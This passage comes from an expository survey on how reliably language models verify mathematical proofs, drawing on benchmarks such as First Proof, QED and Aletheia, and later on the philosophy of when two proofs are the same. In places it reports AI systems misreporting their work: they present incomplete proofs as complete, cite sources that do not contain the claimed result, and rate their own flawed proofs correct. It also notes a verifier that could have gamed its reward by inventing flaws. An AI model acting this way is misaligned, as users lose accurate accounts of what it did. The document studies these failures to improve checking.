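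Models have some information about how reliable their answers are, but in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that this information is often not enough to pick out the wrong answers. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding mistakes. They simulated a well-calibrated model that scored 0.71 on the scale from 0.5 to 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy. A user would have to discard 52% of the model's right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. At 0.85, the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found in published work on realistic factual questions, the user would still have to discard about 28%.

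In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) want developers to make calibration a main goal of training, and they count a model's misjudgement of its own competence as a form of miscalibration. If Yona and colleagues are right, better calibration alone would still leave many individual errors undetected, though their evidence concerns facts recalled from memory, not mathematical reasoning.

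Some errors occur even though the model has the knowledge to avoid them. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates wrong answers that become right when someone rephrases the question from those that recur under any phrasing. A second look has a better chance with the first kind. (Confusingly, it calls the recurring errors confabulations, the word Farquhar and colleagues use for errors that vary between attempts.)

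### When checking is easier than solving

There is also a good argument that self-checking should work. Kalai and colleagues' inequality implies that a model that classifies statements badly must produce errors, but a model that produces many errors may still classify well. They note that generating valid text is in some sense harder than judging it, because a writer implicitly has to judge every candidate. Finding the factors of 8,051 may require trying many divisors, while checking the answer 83 × 97 takes only one multiplication. A model could therefore solve a problem once in 200 attempts and still recognise the solution.

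Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, report exactly this. A problem from the 2024 AIME asks how many triples of non-negative integers (*a*, *b*, *c*) add up to 300 and satisfy

*a*²*b* + *a*²*c* + *b*²*a* + *b*²*c* + *c*²*a* + *c*²*b* = 6,000,000.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro attempted one problem 200 times. One attempt gave the right answer, 601, and 124 gave the answer 1. When the model graded these solutions many times, the right one averaged 98%, and none of those that answered 1 scored above 36%.

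This is possible partly because the solution is easier to check than to find. Solving the problem requires noticing that the two conditions together amount to (100 − *a*)(100 − *b*)(100 − *c*) = 0, so at least one of the numbers is 100. A checker who sees that equation in a solution only has to expand it. Refuting the answer 1 is easier still, since it takes just two triples that satisfy the conditions, such as (100, 100, 100) and (0, 100, 200).

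Checking is easiest relative to solving when the solution contains the evidence needed to check it, as with a factorisation, a root of an equation or a counterexample. The advantage is smaller when the solution is a claim that something does not exist or cannot be improved, because the checker may have to search for whatever the author missed. Checking a fact recalled from memory is usually no easier than recalling it, since confirming that someone was born on 3 July takes the same knowledge as stating it.

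Written proofs fall in between. The checker does not have to invent the main idea and can verify much of the algebra line by line. But proofs leave out steps, and deciding whether a gap can be filled may be as hard as filling it.

### From self-correction to repeated checking

In the earliest attempts at self-correction, researchers asked a model to reread its answer and repair it. Zhao and colleagues review studies from 2024 in which models did this poorly without outside help. The models often overlooked mistakes but could identify them when the researchers said where to look. External information also helped.

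Zhao and colleagues looked for likely errors where solutions disagreed. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each question and checked each promising one 50 times. In each check, it first rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then looked for mistakes. The program returned the solution with the highest average score, unless the leading solutions were nearly tied and gave different answers. In that case, the model compared them in pairs, found where they diverged and decided which was right at that point.

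| Problem set | One attempt | Vote over 200 attempts | Repeated self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one exam | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

On the AIME exam, at least one of the 200 attempts was right for 11 of the 15 problems. The vote missed seven of those 11, and checking recovered four of them. The full procedure cost roughly $650 per question. Checking did slightly worse than voting on one set of olympiad tasks, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the questions' unusual format.

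To measure the checker's mistakes, they combined 20 verdicts per solution and set the pass mark so that false acceptances and false rejections were about equally common. The false-acceptance rate was 17% on difficult MATH problems and 7% on a small set of AIME problems. Without the instruction to rewrite the solution first, the rates were 18% and 12%. Someone without an answer key would have to guess the pass mark.

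Models did far worse with a simple prompt. Zhao and colleagues gave five commercial models hard cases left over from their experiments. The rate at which the models accepted wrong solutions ranged from 31% for OpenAI's o1-preview to 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Taking the majority of five verdicts lowered o1-preview's rate to 21% but slightly raised the rate for the other four. Voting among checks, like voting among answers, can't correct an error that most of the votes share.

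Checking became more accurate as the number of attempts grew, even on questions where the attempts already included a right answer. Zhao and colleagues think this is because a larger pool is more likely to contain a well-written solution, which is easier to verify. But good presentation can also mislead. Of the three research drafts that *Theorist Toolbox* compares, the most polished had been verified the least.

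### Checkers trained on written proofs

Zhao and colleagues scored their system on final answers, but a faulty argument can also reach the right answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge the argument itself. Experts graded proofs 1 if they were sound, 0.5 if they had only minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fatally flawed. The training rewarded the model for matching these grades.

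The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing the flaw. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the flaws in the verifier's report were real. With this addition, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on test data, and the grades stayed as accurate as before.

They then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. On hard problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each 64 times and revised the best ones, stopping after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam. These are strong results for a model checking its own work. But the experts graded only the highest-scoring proof for each problem,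 so the results do not show how often a wrong proof passes all 64 checks.

In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by the model replaced the human graders. The automatic labels matched expert judgement well in spot checks. But the procedure labelled a proof correct if no check found a genuine flaw, so a flawed proof would have entered the training data as correct if every check missed its flaws.

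In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of requiring a proof to pass many checks. They used three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release (GA), one trained further on examples of proofs and checks (SFT), and one trained with reinforcement learning to write proofs (RL). Each version graded 300 olympiad proofs eight times, and a proof passed only if it got full marks all eight times.

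| Checks required | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 by GA | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| 8 by RL | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| 8 by SFT | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| 16, by RL and SFT | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 24, by all three | 1.1% | 82.9% |

The strictest rules accepted very few wrong proofs, but they also rejected about four in five correct ones. Relaxing the 16-check rule to allow two dissenting verdicts raised the false acceptance rate from 1.1% to 17%. A high rejection rate is tolerable when a system can keep revising a proof until it passes, but less so when someone wants a verdict on one proof.

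Three other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, supplied the labels in this test, acting as a jury in place of people. The system's official result at the 2026 IMO gives some reason to doubt such labels. Human graders awarded it 30 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, while the Nemotron checkers and the jury each put the total at about 32. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where the human graders gave the submitted proofs one point each. The system was still searching for better proofs of both when time ran out, so neither had passed all 16 checks. But the jury overrated them too, and Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the checkers and the jury miss the same flaws. If the jury also missed flaws among the 300 proofs, the actual false-acceptance rates are higher than those in the table.

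Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with human judges on 89.3% of 292 proofs, nearly as often as two human judges agreed with each other (90.4%). Since 64% of the proofs were wrong, GPT-5 accepted at most about 17% of the wrong ones. Training on the human grades raised a small model's accuracy at grading proofs from 70.7% to 83.8%.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained much worse results on university-level mathematics in *AdvancedMathBench*. They collected 888 model-written proofs, favouring those on which a small model's repeated checks had disagreed, and had experts judge them. The table compares how well five models wrote proofs for undergraduate problems with how well they checked the 888 proofs.

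| Model | Problems solved | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5% | 27% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 62% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 29% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 51% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 61% | 5% |

Skill at solving problems is evidently a poor guide to how a model will behave as a checker. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best solver in the study, yet it accepted more invalid proofs than gpt-oss-120b, which solved about a third as many problems. Some of the variation between models reflects strictness, since the models that accepted the most invalid proofs also rejected the fewest valid ones. Even a correct rejection did not always mean that the model had understood what was wrong with the proof. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but its explanation matched the experts' in only 55%.

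### A model's own work, a fresh context and a different model

Dekoninck and colleagues also tested whether models judge their own proofs less well than other models' proofs, and three out of four did. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 79.4% of its own proofs correctly, o4-mini 81.3% and o3 76.9%, and each scored lower on its own proofs than on any other model's. The other three models judged the same proofs more accurately, though in some cases by less than a point, so the difficulty of the proofs doesn't fully explain the low scores. The exception was Qwen3-235B, which scored 84.4% on its own proofs. Because these figures measure accuracy, they don't show directly whether the models were too lenient with themselves.

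It might help to have the model check its solution in a fresh context, without the reasoning that produced the error. When Shao and colleagues asked their proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when their separate verifier easily found flaws. But that verifier had also been specially trained, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the separation helped. The researchers reduced the problem by rewarding the proof-writing model for assessing its own proofs honestly, with about a quarter of the total reward depending on this.

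A model can miss more mistakes when it checks a solution with too little context. When Zhao and colleagues split a solution into pieces and had each piece checked in a separate conversation, false acceptance on the MATH problems rose from 17% to 23%.

Changing the model helps only if the new checker is good enough. When the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash checked solutions by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the system solved 84 of the 140 LiveBench reasoning questions, compared with 97 when Pro checked its own. Using a different model worked better in *Theorist Toolbox*, where OpenAI's Codex had instructions to refute claims by Claude Opus 4.8. The pair caught three false claims, including a result on balancing a budget that a single pass would have missed. That is encouraging, but it is only one example, and *LLMs as a Jury* found that models from different developers still make many of the same mistakes.

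### What one check and four checks are worth

Suppose 5% of a model's solutions are right, and a checker passes 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, 50 are right, and 45 of these pass. Of the 950 wrong ones, 95 pass. So only 45 of the 140 solutions that pass are right, or about 32%.

Suppose three more checks follow, and the user keeps only solutions that pass all four. The result depends on whether the checks miss the same flaws or different ones. In every case below, the checks wrongly reject correct solutions independently of one another.

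| | Right solutions left | Wrong solutions left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Four checks with independent errors | 33 | 0.1 | 99.7% |
| Four checks that all miss the flaw in 10 of the 95 | 33 | 10 | 76% |
| Four checks that all miss the flaw in all 95 | 33 | 95 | 26% |

If the checks make independent errors, four of them are almost conclusive. If all four miss the same flaws, the extra checks remove no wrong solutions and reject some right ones, which leaves the user worse off than after one check. The third case may be the most realistic, and no number of further checks would remove its last ten wrong solutions.

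Moshkov and colleagues' results show how the mistakes of three checkers, all versions of the same model, overlap. The SFT version accepted eight wrong proofs. If the other versions' errors had been independent of SFT's, the RL version would have accepted about one of those eight and the GA version two or three. RL actually accepted two and GA accepted six. A shared origin therefore does not determine how much checkers' mistakes overlap, though eight proofs are too few to measure the overlap well. In *LeanPRM* (2026), all four checkers in one comparison mislabelled the same 26 proofs.

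The 16-check rule accepted 25 of Moshkov and colleagues' 300 proofs, and the jury considered 23 of those correct. The rule accepted only 1.1% of the wrong proofs, but it also rejected most of the correct ones, so 8% of the proofs it accepted were wrong. One of the two wrong proofs had only a minor formal gap. The other used a false claim about symmetry, which a single counterexample refutes, to show that its answer was the best possible. All 24 checks by the three versions gave this proof full marks.

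## How do model checkers compare with human experts on new research?

The labels in that test came from other models. Finding the flaws that models miss in new research requires specialists to read the proofs. Since the end of 2025, several groups have had mathematicians read proofs that a model had rated correct or that the developers running it believed were correct.

### Aletheia and 700 Erdős problems

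Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In December 2025 Google DeepMind gave the 700 problems then listed there as open to Aletheia, a research agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, checks it with its own verifier and revises it. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many solutions survived each stage.

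| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Aletheia attempted the problem | 700 |
| Its verifier passed the solution | 212 |
| People could mark the solution clearly right or wrong | 200 |
| The mathematics was sound | 63 |
| The solution also answered the question Erdős intended | 13 |

The verifier was wrong about 137 of the 200 solutions (68.5%). Another 50 were valid answers to a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Aletheia did not have the site's list of conventions, so it sometimes took a technical term in a different standard sense. It correctly solved Problem 75 as stated on the site, which had copied the statement accurately from a paper by Erdős. Outside experts then found that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

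Of the 13 solutions that remained, Aletheia found five in the literature and derived three that had already been published. The other five seem to be new, though three settle only part of a problem, and Liu counts only four new solutions. Feng and colleagues had at one point counted nine, but the number fell as experts traced earlier results. The experts spent longer tracing these results and working out what the problems meant than checking the proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 mix new proofs with literature searches and the 700 include problems that were never really open.

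The human verdicts are not perfect either. Mathematicians who mostly worked in other fields made a quick first pass and narrowed the pool to 27 solutions, which specialists then examined closely. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the quick pass may have been noisier. The figures also do not show how many of the 488 solutions the verifier rejected were correct.

### First Proof: what developers believed and what referees accepted

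*First Proof* (2026) consists of ten questions that a group of mathematicians took from their own research and published in February 2026. They had already answered the questions in proofs of at most five pages but had not made the proofs public. Anyone could try the questions for a week before the answers came out. The organisers did not grade this first batch, so the evidence comes from the developers and the experts who read their attempts.

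OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days after the attempts, five proofs had a high chance of being correct. The company had also believed its proof of the second problem, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Both people and a model misjudged that proof, because staff had chosen the best of several attempts for some problems and used ChatGPT to help with verification.

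Aletheia did better by answering fewer problems. It released solutions to six and, as *RMA* (2026) notes, none for the other four. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a majority of experts judged each of the six correct, with disagreement only on Problem 8. In its own grading, *RMA* calls a solution inconclusive unless all the experts agree, a stricter rule that would leave Aletheia with five. Counting by problem also leaves out a failed proof. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* examined two Aletheia proofs for Problem 7 and found that one was valid and the other contained a well-hidden fatal error.

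For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists to grade the results without knowing which system had written them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the editors' verdicts on 39 submissions. In the table, "accepted" means essentially flawless or needing minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix it without a further review.

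| System | Accepted | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 |

ProofCouncil, the UCLA system and Momus are harnesses, meaning programs that call existing models many times to plan, write and check a solution. Momus's developers say that timeouts corrupted its run. *ProofCouncil* (2026), written by that system's developers, attributes its missing tenth submission to repeated errors in OpenAI's service.

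The systems seldom warned that they had failed. The editors' summaries describe a system as admitting that its solution was partial in only five of the 22 submissions that fell short, and in one of those five it then carried on as if the proof were complete. Referees repeatedly found that the systems worked through the routine parts in detail and rushed the hardest step, often by citing a paper that didn't contain the needed result. On a metric geometry problem, ChatGPT credited an earlier paper with a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, then deduced the answer from that theorem. In another submission, ChatGPT cited a result as holding everywhere when it held only almost everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues say that someone outside the field would have had trouble isolating that mistake.

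The referees had to rate correct mathematics as "minor revisions" or better, however bad the citations were, so acceptance did not mean that a journal would have published the solution. One accepted ProofCouncil solution followed an earlier paper line by line in places, down to its labels, without citing it.

The third batch, in October 2026, gave systems a reason to hold back doubtful answers, because a wrong solution could score as low as −1 while submitting nothing scored zero. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven. GPT-6 Astra still submitted a solution to every problem, so three of its solutions fell short. Anthropic's Siege, a set of instructions for Claude Opus 5.5, withheld answers to the five problems it was least able to answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical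 Discovery* (2026) reports that three of Siege's five submissions counted as correct, so two failed even after this selection.

ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra is some evidence that a harness can help a model avoid mistakes. But the lead cannot be credited to checking alone. According to the list of entrants in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), ProofCouncil also used GPT-6 Astra Pro and models from Anthropic and Google, and it cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra.

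### QED's 17 accepted proofs

QED, an open-source harness for proving research-level statements, has the best record so far. For *QED* (2026), An, Ye and colleagues asked seven experts or expert groups for research projects with no known solution and collected 18. In the runs with GPT-5.5 as the verifier, QED produced 214 candidate proofs. The verifier accepted 17, and the experts who had proposed the problems accepted all 17.

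The prover and the verifier both ran on GPT-5.5, in separate calls, and the verifier saw the problem and the proof but not the prover's reasoning. Separate calls alone are unlikely to explain the result, because An and colleagues' earliest version also used them and accepted wrong proofs more often. The researchers attributed this to the verifier sharing the prover's habits of reasoning.

The later verifier works in stages:

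1. It compares the statement that the proof establishes with the original problem word by word, and fails the proof for any change.
2. It checks that the proof covers every part of the problem and contains a real argument.
3. It looks up each citation and confirms that the source contains the exact statement and that the proof meets the statement's conditions.
4. It checks that the proof's intermediate claims, taken together, would imply the result.
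5. It applies any extra rules that experts have supplied.
6. Only if the proof passes all this does it check the argument line by line.

The prover also has to mark each hard, original step and write it out in full, and the verifier checks those steps for phrases such as "clearly". These rules target the faults that First Proof's referees repeatedly found. When An and colleagues removed the marking rule on two probability problems, the prover worked out the easier lower bound but only sketched the harder upper bound. Without the citation check, one attempt relied on a theorem that appears only in unpublished notes.

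Seventeen successes are still a small sample. If a share *q* of the proofs the verifier accepts were wrong, the chance that 17 accepted proofs are all right would be (1 − *q*)¹⁷. This is 5% when *q* is about 16%, so at 95% confidence, up to about 16% of accepted proofs could be wrong.

That calculation assumes that the 17 proofs are independent, and they probably are not. *Lower Bounds for Advection-Diffusion Equations* (2026) describes QED's work on a single project about fluid equations, in which the verifier accepted 14 of 66 candidates and the expert confirmed all 14. Most of the 17 seem to come from that project. QED solved five projects in all. If the 17 proofs are only as informative as five independent ones, the upper limit rises from 16% to 45%.

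### Why the records differ

Aletheia's verifier passed 200 solutions, of which 137 were wrong, while QED's passed 17, none of them wrong. Even a good checker passes mostly wrong solutions when few are right, but the figures don't suggest that right solutions were rarer among Aletheia's attempts at the Erdős problems. At least 63 of its 700 solutions were right (9%), compared with at least 17 of QED's 214 (8%).

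Aletheia's verifier seems to have accepted wrong solutions more often than QED's. If every solution that Aletheia's verifier rejected was wrong, it checked 625 wrong solutions and passed 137 of them, a false-acceptance rate of 22%. If some of the rejected solutions were right, the rate was higher. If every candidate that QED's verifier rejected was wrong, it checked 197 wrong candidates and passed none, which would put its rate below about 1.5% at 95% confidence. The comparison is rough because QED's candidates include successive revisions of the same proof, and some of those may have had obvious faults.

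The verifiers' different purposes may explain part of the gap. Feng and colleagues used theirs to cut 700 solutions down to a number that a small team could read, and such a filter can be useful even if it lets wrong solutions through. QED's verifier decides when to stop searching, so a false acceptance would end the search with a wrong proof. QED also used a newer model, and its problems were stated by people still working on them. Clear statements would have prevented many of Aletheia's 50 answers to unintended questions, but not the 137 that were mathematically wrong.

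How the results were collected also affects the comparison. QED's figure of 17 out of 17 covers one choice of verifier, and the experts knew that the system had accepted the proofs they were reading. First Proof's referees saw good and bad submissions together, and its organisers chose the problems before testing and published every result. An and colleagues withheld details of some unsuccessful projects because mathematicians were still working on them. None of these studies changed one factor while holding the others fixed, so it is still unclear how much of QED's success came from its checking rules.

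### OpenAI's October manuscripts

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 are a much larger test, but experts have barely begun checking them. They concern 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days later. OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

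Lean, a proof assistant, had checked complete formal proofs for 42% of the results, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original questions. For the rest, readers had to rely on the model's written argument and whatever checking OpenAI had done. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders could not tell how many attempts had failed for most of the results or how the successful ones were chosen.

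By 10 October, three proofs had been withdrawn and another 14 had needed repairs. If each concerned a different problem, that is just under 5% of the 372. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in mathematics at this level, and a proof with a fixable gap would have counted as accepted in First Proof. But four days is very little time to find errors in hundreds of specialised papers, so the 17 are a minimum.

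An undetected error could also affect more than one result. One manuscript answers Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals, the question of whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other manuscripts from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. A specialist could therefore find every step of the proof valid and still not know whether the theorem had been proved.

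### Mistakes in human work

Comparing models with experts assumes the experts are right, and sometimes they are not. For example, a grader who relies on an answer key that contains a mistake will reject correct work.

Such mistakes can survive even in the official solutions to a well-known competition. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to review the theory problems and official solutions from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad before testing a Gemini agent on the problems. The model reported a few errors, and the researchers confirmed that all of them were real. They found no earlier public mention of any of them, even though other groups had already used the same problems to test models.

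*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, corrected its list after a second review found that one question had already been answered in the literature. It also removed a group theory problem after an audit of a preprint that claimed to solve it. The group constructed in the preprint had a non-inner automorphism, a kind of symmetry that apparently defeats the construction. The compilers used AI agents for much of this auditing.

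These cases show that models can catch mistakes that people have missed, but they don't give an error rate for human checking. There seems to be no reliable estimate of that rate for published proofs. Journals don't normally have a second set of experts recheck accepted papers, and a mistake may go unnoticed for years if nobody needs the result. A referee's approval doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct, either. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of mathematical proof-checking, cites the American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines, which place the main responsibility for correctness on the author. Before the second batch, First Proof had a specialist check each of its own human solutions, and the authors revised some of them as a result.

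### How often experts disagree

Experts usually agree about whether a research proof works, at least when they know the field well. The editors' summaries for First Proof's second batch describe clear splits over only two of the 39 submissions, both from ProofCouncil. For a solution in computability theory, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and the other "minor revisions". For a solution to a matroid problem, the referees debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. The proof relied on a claim missing from the literature, which the referees thought was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

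First Proof's referees disagreed twice, but neither time about whether to accept the solution. They agreed more than Dekoninck and colleagues' olympiad judges, who differed on about one proof in ten. But First Proof's referees worked in their own specialities, and their verdicts were not fully independent because they could ask one another mathematical questions.

Disagreement among referees also affects how researchers measure model checkers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test for them from the second batch's referee reports. On the organisers' advice, it left out one system whose proofs each contained many errors, and it kept only the remaining solutions on which the referees agreed. This makes the human labels more trustworthy, but the test doesn't measure how a model would handle a case like the matroid proof.

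### What expert checking costs

Human grading is slow even when the solutions are short. First Proof's 30 referees met for two days in June. If each of them worked eight hours a day, they spent 480 hours on the 39 submissions, or about 12 hours each. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions cost $117 in total. By October, GPT-6 Astra could produce ten for $36, but grading the third batch still took 30 reviewers two days.

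Grading university-level proofs also takes a lot of expert time. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of automated grading, 48 evaluators with doctoral training in mathematics or theoretical computer science spent more than 1,000 hours on model-written proofs. Two of them graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

Refereeing OpenAI's 722 manuscripts at 12 hours each would take about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. The true figure is probably much higher, since First Proof limited the solutions in its second batch to 12 pages, while one of OpenAI's manuscripts is 199 pages long. Specialists in dozens of fields would also have to share the work, and they have their own research to do.

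The shortage of expert time also limits what anyone can learn about the checkers. An and colleagues did not test QED with each of its rules removed across all 18 projects, because every version would have produced more proofs for volunteers to read. For problems outside probability, they asked an expert to judge at most one proof each. If experts found no errors, 59 independent accepted proofs would lower the upper limit on the verifier's error rate among accepted proofs from 16% to 5%, and 299 would lower it to 1%. At First Proof's pace, refereeing 299 proofs would take about 3,600 hours.

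## When do two solutions use the same approach?

A user who cannot afford a referee can at least compare several solutions to the same problem. What the comparison is worth depends on how much the solutions have in common. Suppose several proofs of a theorem all use one lemma. The lemma has a 10% chance of being false, and the rest of each proof has a 20% chance of containing a serious mistake, independently of the others. If *s* is the chance that the shared part is wrong and *u* the chance that the rest of any one proof is wrong, the chance that at least one of *n* proofs is sound is

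(1 − *s*)(1 − *u*ⁿ).

When the proofs all rely on the same lemma, the chance that at least one is sound is 72% for one proof, 86% for two and 90% for ten. Adding more proofs would not raise it above 90%, because a false lemma would invalidate them all. If two proofs share nothing and each has the same 72% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.28², or 92%.

Repeating an approach protects against mistakes in carrying it out, and using a different approach also protects against a flaw in the idea itself. If the solutions end in a number, getting the same number from different approaches is further evidence that it is correct. Proofs of a given theorem all reach the same conclusion, so there is little to compare except their approaches.

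### Hilbert's 24th problem

David Hilbert's 1900 list of 23 open problems in mathematics omitted a 24th that he had drafted. He wanted a way to show that a proof is the simplest possible, which led him to ask how two proofs of the same theorem are related. In his note on the problem, he wrote that one should keep working until one has derived each proof from the other or can see exactly which different conditions and aids they use. He added that "it is necessary to investigate the area lying between the two routes" (English translation quoted in Kahle and Oitavem, 2018).

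Wagner (2026), in *This proof which is not one*, gives an example to try this on. The sum of the first *n* odd numbers, 1 + 3 + … + (2*n* − 1), is *n*². One proof is a picture in which an L-shaped strip of 2*n* − 1 cells turns a square of side *n* − 1 into a square of side *n*. Another is a proof by induction, which uses the equation (*n* − 1)² + (2*n* − 1) = *n*². Each step of the algebra corresponds to adding one strip, so either proof is easy to get from the other. But the picture is convincing because it shows where the cells lie, and the algebra leaves that out. Wagner finds reasons both for and against calling them the same proof.

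Hilbert's note sets no limit on what someone may use to get from one proof to the other, which makes the test too easy to pass. Dawson (2015), in *Why Prove it Again?*, a book about alternative proofs, points out that any two theorems that follow from the same axioms imply each other, however unrelated they are, because one can always derive the second from the axioms and ignore the first. Someone could likewise claim to derive one proof from another without using the first proof at all.

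### Removing the detours

Logicians later looked for an exact definition of when two proofs are the same. Straßburger (2006), in *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs*, describes two trivial definitions. One counts two proofs as the same whenever they prove the same statement, and the other only when they are identical as written. A useful definition has to fall somewhere in between.

In 1971, Dag Prawitz proposed that two proofs are the same if they have the same normal form, which is what remains once all detours are removed. Proving a general statement only to use it once is a detour. For example, to show that 12² is even, someone might first prove that the square of every even number is even, because if *n* = 2*m* then *n*² = 2 × 2*m*², and then apply this to 12. Someone else might just calculate that 12² = (2 × 6)² = 2 × 72. Prawitz's procedure removes the detour in the first proof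 by substituting 12 into the general argument. This leaves the direct calculation, so the two proofs are the same by his criterion.

The logician Solomon Feferman objected that the version with the general statement contains more information. Prawitz replied that he thought of a proof as the result of applying certain operations, not as a collection of sentences. Both positions seem reasonable, because a reader who wants to learn something will prefer the general version, while someone who only wants to know whether 12² is even can treat the two versions as the same proof.

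Straßburger also objects that removing detours can make a proof enormously longer. A lemma that a proof uses a thousand times has to appear a thousand times in the normal form. The criterion can therefore treat a readable one-page proof as the same as one too long for anyone to read.

Prawitz's criterion also breaks down in classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics, which allows proof by contradiction. Classical rules let someone combine any two proofs of the same statement into a single proof that takes a detour through a claim neither needs. The standard procedure for removing the detour can leave either of the original proofs. Under the criterion, removing a detour never changes which proof it is, so each original is the same proof as the combination, and the two originals are the same as each other. No theorem then has more than one proof. *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization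 and Generality* (Došen, 2003) gives several versions of this collapse. The criterion does much better in intuitionistic logic, which does not allow proof by contradiction in general.

### How far a proof generalises

Joachim Lambek suggested a different criterion in the late 1960s, which Došen developed under the name "generality". Two proofs are the same if they remain valid under the same generalisations. Suppose the premise is "*p* and *p*" and the conclusion is *p*. One proof takes the first half of the premise and the other takes the second half. If the premise becomes "*p* and *q*", the first proof yields *p* and the second yields *q*. The two proofs are therefore different, although they had the same premise and conclusion.

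Prawitz's criterion also separates these two proofs, but it does not always agree with the criterion of generality. For example, one proof of "if *p* then *p*, and if *p* then *p*" proves "if *p* then *p*" once and uses it twice, while another proves the two halves separately. Removing the detour through the shared result turns the first proof into the second, so they have the same normal form and are the same proof by Prawitz's criterion. They are different by the criterion of generality, because the second generalises to "if *p* then *p*, and if *q* then *q*", while the first does not, since it uses a single result for both halves. *A New Conjecture About Identity of Proofs* (2021) also notes that criteria of these two types can give incompatible answers.

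When Došen wrote, nobody had extended the generality criterion beyond propositional logic, which cannot express phrases like "for every number". He conceded it might seem hopeless to apply either criterion to two actual proofs of Pythagoras's theorem, but he suspected the obstacle was the length of fully formal proofs, not the principles.

### Gowers's question

In 2007 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked the readers of his blog when two proofs are essentially the same. He wanted to know what mathematicians mean by this in practice, which is usually looser than a logician's definition.

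The irrationality of √2 is a good test case. If √2 were a fraction *a*/*b*, with *a* and *b* positive whole numbers, then *a*² would equal 2*b*². One proof shows that *a* and then *b* must be even, so halving both gives a smaller pair that satisfies the same equation. Another replaces *a* and *b* with 2*b* − *a* and *a* − *b*, which are also smaller and satisfy the equation. Either step could be repeated forever, which is impossible because positive whole numbers cannot keep getting smaller. The proofs count as one if we compare their outline, known as infinite descent, but as two if we compare how they find the smaller pair. The blog post *descending proofs into algorithms* (2016) notes that the website Cut the Knot lists 28 proofs that √2 is irrational. According to the post, all of them seem to rely either on some form of descent or on a contradiction added as a formality.

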